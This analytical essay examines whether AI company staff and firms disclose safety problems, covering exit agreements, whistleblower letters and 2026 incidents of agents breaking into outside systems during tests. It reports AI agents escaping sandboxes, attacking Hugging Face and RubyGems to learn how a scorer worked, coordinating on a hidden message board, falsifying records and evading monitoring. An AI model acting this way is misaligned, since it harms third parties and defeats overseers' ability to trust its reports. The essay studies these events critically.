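It would be much stronger evidence if a dated message showed that an executive knew about a particular safety problem and suggested keeping it from the board until a funding round closed. The journal extracts that the two sides published contain nothing like this. The trial was not a thorough search for such a message either, because the judge did not want the case to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

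### Executives who warn the public

In public, AI executives often present themselves as having a duty to warn. In May 2023, Altman and other chief executives signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to The New Atlantis. OpenAI later promised to be transparent about risks such as AI systems escaping human control, according to a news article reposted on europe.pub. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

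Musk similarly argued in court that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He may believe this, but he also owned a for-profit competitor and was asking the court to dismantle OpenAI's for-profit arm.

Warnings can help a company in less obvious ways. Saying that AI could threaten humanity implies that it is extremely powerful, which may interest investors. A reputation for taking danger seriously also helps with recruitment. Campbell, for example, said OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity attracted her to the company. If a slowdown applies to every developer, the companies in front may keep their lead. Musk seems to have understood the value of appearing principled. In 2017, he told Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI "must tell the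 story and not lose moral high ground" as it became more commercial.

None of this proves that the warnings are insincere, since an executive can want to protect the public and also notice that saying so is good for business. The warnings may also frighten customers or lead to regulations that cost the company money, and a slowdown could hurt Anthropic as well as its competitors.

But a general warning does a company much less harm than admitting to a specific safety problem. Altman's warnings that advanced AI could be dangerous apply equally to Google and Anthropic, whereas if he said that OpenAI had skipped a safety review, customers could switch to a competitor and regulators would know whom to investigate. Altman signed the extinction statement about six months before the board dismissed him for a lack of candour. If the directors were right about him, an executive can warn publicly about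 AI in general while giving his board unreliable information about his own company's models.

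## Exit agreements, equity and leaving in order to speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away shares that former employees had earned while they worked there. This could discourage them from criticising the company, even though former employees should find it easier than current ones to criticise an AI company because they can no longer be dismissed.

### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

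OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. Employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already received. But OpenAI is private, so they can't sell it on a stock market and have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell.

OpenAI told departing employees in a letter that they had 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The paperwork included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. It also had a secrecy clause that made even acknowledging the agreement a breach, as Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. In return for signing, employees kept only what they had already earned.

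OpenAI pressed departing employees to decide quickly whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed for a second article by Piper, the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to get legal advice, but a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another employee was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most people gave in, but one man refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers. He would still own the equity but might be unable to sell it for years. The incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and also let it choose who could take part in tender offers.

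TikTok had a similar rule, which lawyers told Fortune (2024) was unusual but legal, as long as it did not stop or punish complaints to government agencies. If the same reasoning applied to OpenAI, its terms could lawfully deter people from talking to the press or the public, but not from going to a regulator. An employee with a week to decide and no lawyer might not have known that complaints to regulators were treated differently.

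OpenAI's exit terms are an unusually direct test of whether incentives keep people quiet, because they put the exchange of equity for silence in writing. In the study of stock options at companies that misreported their finances, the researchers had to infer that the options were meant to buy silence. The people who faced OpenAI's terms were also leaving anyway, so they were not choosing between speaking and keeping their jobs.

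But the test concerns criticism more than disclosure. Staff had promised when they joined to keep company information confidential, and refusing to sign the exit agreement did not cancel that promise. A former employee who refused could call OpenAI reckless, but could still be sued for describing the failed safety test that led them to think so.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo turned down

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the exit agreement even though he had about \$2 million in equity at stake, according to TIME.

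In an online discussion started by a user called simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth \$2 million, the family's total wealth was about \$2.35 million, and losing the equity would have left them with about \$350,000. Both figures are rough, and he said the equity was hard to value.

Under the simple rule for deciding whether to speak, a person who is certain to lose \$2 million by speaking will do so only if they value speaking at more than \$2 million. If they think there is only a 25% chance that OpenAI will carry out its threat, the threshold falls to \$500,000. Kokotajlo seems to have believed the threat, because he wrote about "the equity I gave up".

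He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in the future, but he wasn't sure what he would want to say, and the prospect of media attention scared him a little. This makes it hard to explain his decision by the hope of immediate fame or a reward.

His refusal may still have helped his career. Another participant in the discussion argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should be disqualified from leading work on AI safety or policy. Someone who hoped for a career in that field might therefore have had a selfish reason to refuse, though probably not one worth giving up most of the family's savings.

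Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Someone else in the discussion asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done by giving the money away. Two people who both see their role as serving the public could answer differently. One might refuse to sign the exit agreement, and the other might sign, sell the equity and donate \$2 million to safety research. An outsider who saw only the signature would probably think the second person put money first.

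The user simeon_c had started the discussion to suggest that donors repay some of Kokotajlo's loss, partly to encourage others to refuse. Kokotajlo may not have needed the money, since a later comment in the thread credits Piper's reporting with getting his equity back, and OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's. But he made his decision before he could have known that, so the decision is still good evidence of what he was willing to lose.

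### How the terms became public

Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The next day Sam Altman apologised for the provision, said he had not known about it, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai".

On 22 May, Piper published documents that made it harder to believe Altman hadn't known about the clauses. He had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023, and other executives had signed the exit letters and agreements. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge. Altman's signature alone doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives do sign long documents without reading them closely. In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor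 Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and to release people who had already agreed to it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

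Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the first article appeared. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem for weeks without telling the people it affected, then released most of them within six days of the article. Lawyers may have needed some of that month to draft new terms, but the timing fits the prediction that companies disclose problems when exposure makes secrecy more damaging to them.

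### The people who signed

AIWI repeats an estimate that the terms bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed that they had been released. The estimate came from a list of people who had left OpenAI. Several people on it have since said they never signed, so the figure is better treated as the number who might have signed.

Nobody knows how many of the people who signed exit agreements had something critical to say. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 99 sign the agreement, and one refuses and speaks out. The public would hear from one critic whether 50 of the 100 wanted to criticise the company or only two did, but the agreement would have silenced 49 critics in the first case and one in the second.

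The secrecy clause made the silence even harder to interpret, because people who had signed could not explain why they were silent. The clause also remained in force for a while after the threat ended. One former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him from the agreement, but he realised that he might still not be allowed to admit it had existed, so he asked the company for permission first.

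Some evidence suggests that people spoke once they were free to. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, was under one of these agreements until shortly before he signed a public letter about AI companies in June 2024. But another former employee, who had also signed one and later worked on outside evaluations, wrote that the fear of losing money had never affected any decision. They had wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would share confidential information with them. Confidentiality rules and the companies' informal power over researchers' careers seemed to be bigger obstacles to criticism.

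Both accounts come from people who chose to explain themselves. Most of the people who signed haven't done so, and no researcher seems to have asked them how they saw their role. So we can't tell whether Kokotajlo felt a stronger duty to the public than they did, or just had more to say.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, first announced his departure with the words "I resigned". On 17 May, six days before OpenAI released its former staff from its old exit terms, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer also reported his complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. The old terms evidently did not silence everyone, though it isn't clear whether Leike had signed them.

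### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 1 | 4 |
| Former staff | 6 | 2 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. The only current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo said the four at OpenAI feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's summary of a *New York Times* report. The numbers are tiny, but they fit his explanation, since most of the former employees who signed gave their names.

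The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. Staff and former staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support open criticism and let people raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
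4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding because it would let employees decide that the official routes had failed and then publish company information. The signatories accepted that people should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed.

OpenAI had already met part of the first request when it dropped its non-disparagement clause. A week before the letter, it also announced a Safety and Security Committee, but VentureBeat reported that this included many of OpenAI's own board members, so it fell short of being an independent organisation. OpenAI later published a Raising Concerns Policy for its staff.

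Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in 2024 that the company had also included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default, but had never made vested equity depend on them. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly barred him from mentioning it. Losing a severance payment is usually a much smaller threat than losing years of equity, but the secrecy similarly limited what outsiders could learn.

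The letter describes staff as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", which frames their role as serving the public. It contains few specific allegations, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out. Confidentiality agreements may explain this, because describing OpenAI's models was more likely to get the signatories sued than criticising its attitude to risk. The most concrete thing Kokotajlo and his allies revealed was the exit agreement.

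### Equity and exit terms in 2026

The sums at stake have grown since Piper published her articles, when OpenAI was worth about \$80 billion. By September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than \$1 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for close to \$2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. A \$2 million stake in OpenAI in May 2024 would be worth about \$25 million at a \$1 trillion valuation, ignoring any new shares issued since.

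A former OpenAI researcher with \$700,000 of equity, which he considered overvalued, told Fortune in July 2026 that he was "just stuck". The company decides when people in his position can sell, which gives them a reason to avoid annoying it.

A stock market listing would weaken that hold, because former staff could sell to anyone without waiting for a tender offer. It might strengthen the hold at first, because companies usually bar employees from selling for some months after a listing, and a safety scandal in those months could cost the employees a lot of money.

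If OpenAI has kept the commitments it made in May 2024, its standard exit paperwork no longer includes a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI also said then that it expected former employees to remain eligible to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, but Piper noted that it had not committed to letting critics take part in tender offers. Confidentiality agreements still apply, and they cover most of what an insider would need to reveal to disclose a specific safety problem.

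### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The first post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and its equity starts to vest after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He didn't say how much equity he gave up, but if he had a grant worth \$4 million (an invented figure) that vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have earned him \$500,000.

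Coxon's sacrifice differed from Kokotajlo's. Anyone who leaves before their equity vests loses it, whatever they say about the company, so Coxon gave up money by leaving when he did, not by speaking. He could have waited, collected the first instalment and then published the same posts. That makes it less likely that he was acting for money, but it doesn't show how he would have responded to a threat against equity he already owned. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which could give him a reason to damage its main competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

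Axios called him a whistleblower, but he disclosed no specific safety problem or incident at Anthropic. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. His main claim about the present was that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Harici, he also said senior figures sound more cautious in public than in private.

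Coxon's description of his colleagues bears on the prediction that seeing one's role as serving the public can discourage outside disclosure. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no competitor would be as responsible. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead. If he is right, many of them hold the belief that the prediction depends on, but that doesn't establish that it has led any of them to hide a safety problem.

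Two of them also spoke publicly in response. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both still worked at Anthropic and probably had far more equity to lose than Coxon.

Their posts suggest that holding equity doesn't stop people from giving general warnings, at least at a company whose chief executive also gives them. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. That is a more specific admission about Anthropic's own work than anything Coxon said when he left.

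## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

Kokotajlo and Coxon each decided for themselves what to tell the public. OpenAI, as a company, faced the same decision in July 2026 after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI later reported that they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

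### From intrusion to admission

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, that it didn't know which model the agent used, and that it had told law enforcement. The other dates below come from the 37-page technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

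| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems, and staff start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, realises that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
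| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility publicly |

OpenAI admitted responsibility eight days after the intrusion ended, but for seven of those days it apparently didn't know its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. Once it had evidence, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The delay was therefore mainly a failure to detect the intrusion rather than a failure to disclose it.

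This conclusion depends on OpenAI's own account of when it knew. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI staff first saw signs of an escape over the weekend of 18–19 July. Hugging Face would also know if OpenAI had misreported their contacts on 17 and 20 July. But the independent investigators OpenAI later invited did not examine how the company had handled the incident.

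### Warnings before the intrusion

Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a shared software tool as a message board for agents, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board during ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared tool had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the tool and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

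The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff may therefore have failed to disclose problems inside the company, as well as failing to detect them. OpenAI's accounts do not make clear whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone, or why the staff on call in June let the test continue.

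Fear of retaliation seems an unlikely explanation. Models often cheat on tests, so the team may have thought this was a familiar nuisance. OpenAI also acknowledged that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so reporting it may not have been anyone's job. The company has since promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test. Such rules would give staff a written duty to report, like the one internal auditors have.

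OpenAI also wrote that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Before the incident, it had focused this kind of monitoring more on staff's use of coding agents than on research tests. Monitoring takes money and computing power, so the incentive to limit it can leave incidents undetected and therefore undisclosed, even if nobody decides to hide them.

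OpenAI made one disclosure before any publicity. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the shared software tool, about a vulnerability that the agents had exploited. But reporting a flaw in a supplier's product is standard practice in computer security, and it does a company far less harm than admitting to an attack on another company.

### What each account added

OpenAI released its account in stages over five weeks. On the day it published its technical report, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

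| Account | What it added |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first statement, 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility; the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unnamed model |
| Updates to the statement, 28–29 July | The agents' use of four accounts on four other services; the name of the software they had exploited; the fact that the stronger model was a research prototype; the hiring of outside experts |
| Talk at the Black Hat security conference, 5 August | The message board; similar activity since May; the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
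| OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | When OpenAI detected what; the missed warnings; agents' misuse of Hugging Face users' credentials in May; evidence that training had rewarded similar behaviour |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | The scale of the attack (about 700 agents); the agents' reasons for joining it; their attempts to falsify records |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught the agents during the intrusion. The alert came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The statement didn't mention the earlier warnings or give dates for the intrusion or the discovery.

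The headline of OpenAI's announcement presented OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners, and the text recommended OpenAI's models to people who defend computer systems. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But OpenAI described its findings as preliminary and published them a day after linking the breach to one of its models, so it may not have known much more than it disclosed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

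On 25 July Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Two days earlier Greg Brockman had avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI released its update on 28 July, just after Hugging Face published a 23-page account to which OpenAI had contributed. Reuters reported the same day that the agents had also got into a system at the cloud company Modal Labs. The system turned out to belong to one of Modal's customers. Some of what OpenAI added was therefore already coming out elsewhere.

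The two reports of 26 August differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out the answers days earlier and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, does acknowledge that most of the agents already had the right answers.

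The reports also seem to disagree about the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its monitors see. These statements may refer to different logs or different test runs. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would worry less about whether the company can trust its own records.

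OpenAI kept some facts out of both reports. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. It also withheld the name of a service where the agents had stored files. The outside investigators' report omits some information about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which OpenAI removed on the grounds that it was intellectual property.

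### The terms of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, which increased their sample from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly \$400,000, to analyse far more text than three people could read in that time.

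This meant relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they could not rule out that some of its analysis was misleading.

OpenAI chose the period the reviewers would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour, including one OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100.

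A company that sets the scope of an investigation can let investigators examine its models but not its managers. The scope here left out the questions that matter most for disclosure: what staff knew in May and June, whom they told, and when OpenAI realised it was responsible. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not challenge anything in it.

The redactions are less worrying than the scope. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe their terms in public. The investigators stated on the first page that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

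Wijk and colleagues thought their inquiry set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. OpenAI gave them access nine days after it had linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, while its own investigation was still under way. It shared the agents' unredacted reasoning with them, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this had affected some of their judgement calls during editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. METR's concern was partly public-spirited, unlike an auditor's fear of losing clients, because restraint now might lead to more disclosure later. This is some of the most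 direct support for the prediction that wanting to serve the public can make people more guarded about what they publish.

### The attack on RubyGems

On 11 September, about two weeks after the two reports, a nonprofit called the Nightingale Collective linked OpenAI to an earlier attack. In May, agents had uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a repository of software for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The agents were mostly collecting public documents from British local councils, but they also tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded.

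Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its and described their tasks as benign. A week earlier, the same nonprofit had reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-known German wiki.

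Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence about RubyGems. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its logs, even after the Hugging Face intrusion, or it knew about the attack and chose not to contact RubyGems.

One detail in OpenAI's August report suggests that the company didn't know about the mass upload to RubyGems. The report's timeline gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that agents had written to an outside platform, about two weeks after the upload. If OpenAI had known about the upload, it would have been publishing a date that outsiders could disprove. However, the entry may cover only the systems involved in the Hugging Face investigation, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI knew.

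### How risky was silence?

OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role in the Hugging Face intrusion secret, whether or not the intrusion met California's threshold for mandatory reporting. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told law enforcement, including the FBI, according to a Reuters report that Forlini cites. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI within days.

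In the earlier invented example, telling the truth cost a company \$50 million and being caught later cost \$200 million. If the chance of exposure is 90%, silence costs \$180 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would confess. If the victim has noticed nothing and the chance is only 5%, silence costs \$10 million on average, and the same company would keep quiet. A company with a strong sense of duty would confess in both cases. OpenAI was in something like the first case, so its prompt admission is weak evidence of what it would do if exposure were unlikely.

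The admission did have legal consequences. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But silence would probably have only delayed these investigations and made them more hostile.

OpenAI's later disclosures are somewhat better evidence. Around the start of October, it announced that it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months. Some of those organisations probably hadn't noticed the activity. But by then outsiders had traced two old attacks to OpenAI within a fortnight, and other AI companies had published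 incidents from their own reviews, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that more would come out. Later that month, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it volunteered that a model in training had reached the internet in September. Its monitoring had caught this within 15 minutes, so the story reflected well on the company.

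## One testing firm, four companies

In the summer of 2026, four companies learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests run by the same supplier, Irregular. Each had to decide whom to tell. Their situations were similar enough for a rough comparison. The Hugging Face intrusion did not allow one because it involved only OpenAI's agents.

Irregular is a start-up in Tel Aviv that runs simulated attacks to test how well new AI models can hack. It generates millions of dollars in annual revenue, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. In the tests that went wrong, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, an exercise called capture the flag. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

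In one test, the fictional company also shared its name with a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm had checked for such overlaps but missed this one, and models from several developers attacked the real site. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

### Who told whom

Anthropic says it notified Irregular of the problem, while Irregular says it informed the developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, took Irregular's statement to mean that it had told all four developers. The dates suggest instead that Anthropic told Irregular, which then told the other three.

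Anthropic began searching its test records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. It found three incidents the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations its models had broken into, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular wrote that it had acted after working with one of its customers, which fits Anthropic's account.

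| Company | Learned of it | Told those affected | Told the public | What came just before | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own search | 27 July (reached two of three at first) | 30 July | OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face | None as such; urged other labs to search too |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August; date not given | 4 August | Anthropic's post; a report by a UK government tester | None as such; said testing standards needed to improve |
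| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | Not stated | 5 August | A report by The Information | None; promised a full account later |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | By 18 September; date not given | 18 September | A report by the *Wall Street Journal* | Said disclosure had not been warranted |

Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days to publish, and Google took about seven weeks. But when Anthropic published, no outsider was known to be asking about Irregular. By the time OpenAI published, Anthropic had named Irregular and urged other companies to check their own tests.

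OpenAI was also under pressure from a second source. On 3 August the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that one of its models had taken unsanctioned actions in a separate test. The institute published its findings the next day, and OpenAI covered both those findings and the Irregular matter in a single post. OpenAI could hardly have kept the institute's findings quiet, and leaving out the Irregular matter would have looked bad if it had emerged later. OpenAI wrote that both were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, although The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) linked Irregular to that breach.

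### Two confirmations after press reports

Meta seems to have admitted the breach in response to the press. The Information, a technology news outlet, broke the story on 5 August, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it the same day. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta as having revealed the breach, which makes the admission sound more voluntary than it probably was. Meta said it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts. It may have been planning to disclose the breach anyway, but it had not done so when the story came out.

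The press also supplied much of the detail. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in its statement and didn't name the model. People familiar with the incident told The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) noted a day later that the date of the test was still unknown.

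Google's case is clearer. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, and Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Senjo M R's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Gemini guessed a password in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, as reported in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

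Google did not announce the breaches publicly, arguing that it had no need to because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It did make sure that the three companies knew, and it notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

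If a breach matters mainly because of the harm to its victims, telling them and the authorities may be enough. But if it is also evidence of how AI models behave when their limits fail, other developers, customers and legislators need to know too. Google's staff could sincerely have taken the narrower view of their duty to outsiders and believed they had met it, though that view also spared Google some bad publicity.

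### When silence gives a company away

Economists have a theory of voluntary disclosure in which companies reveal bad news out of self-interest. If everyone knows that a company has investigated an incident but won't publish the results, people will assume the worst, so a company with only a minor incident does better by describing it. Once those companies have disclosed, the ones still silent look worse, and those with the least bad news now have a reason to disclose too. This process, called unravelling, can continue until only the companies with the worst news stay silent.

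Unravelling depends on outsiders knowing that a company has something to report. In an invented example, 30% of 1,000 companies have had an incident. Companies that search their records and find nothing announce that they found nothing, and all the others stay silent.

| | 20% have searched | 95% have searched |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident, silent | 300 | 300 |
| No incident, searched and said so | 140 | 665 |
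| No incident, not searched, silent | 560 | 35 |
| Chance that a silent company had an incident | 300 ÷ 860 = 35% | 300 ÷ 335 = 90% |

When few companies have searched for incidents, a company's silence raises the estimated chance that it had one only from 30% to 35%, because most silent companies don't know whether they did. Silence becomes almost conclusive evidence of an incident when nearly all companies have searched, even though incidents are equally common in both cases.

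In late July, few outsiders would have expected a company to have searched old test records for breaches. If Anthropic had said nothing on 30 July, outsiders would have inferred very little from its silence, so unravelling doesn't explain its decision to disclose. By the second week of August, three of Irregular's customers had admitted breaches, so silence from any other customer should have looked more suspicious.

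Irregular made that silence harder to interpret. In early August it declined to say whether other clients had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A company with no other cases could easily have said so, but Irregular also had an investigation under way and customers to protect. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then.

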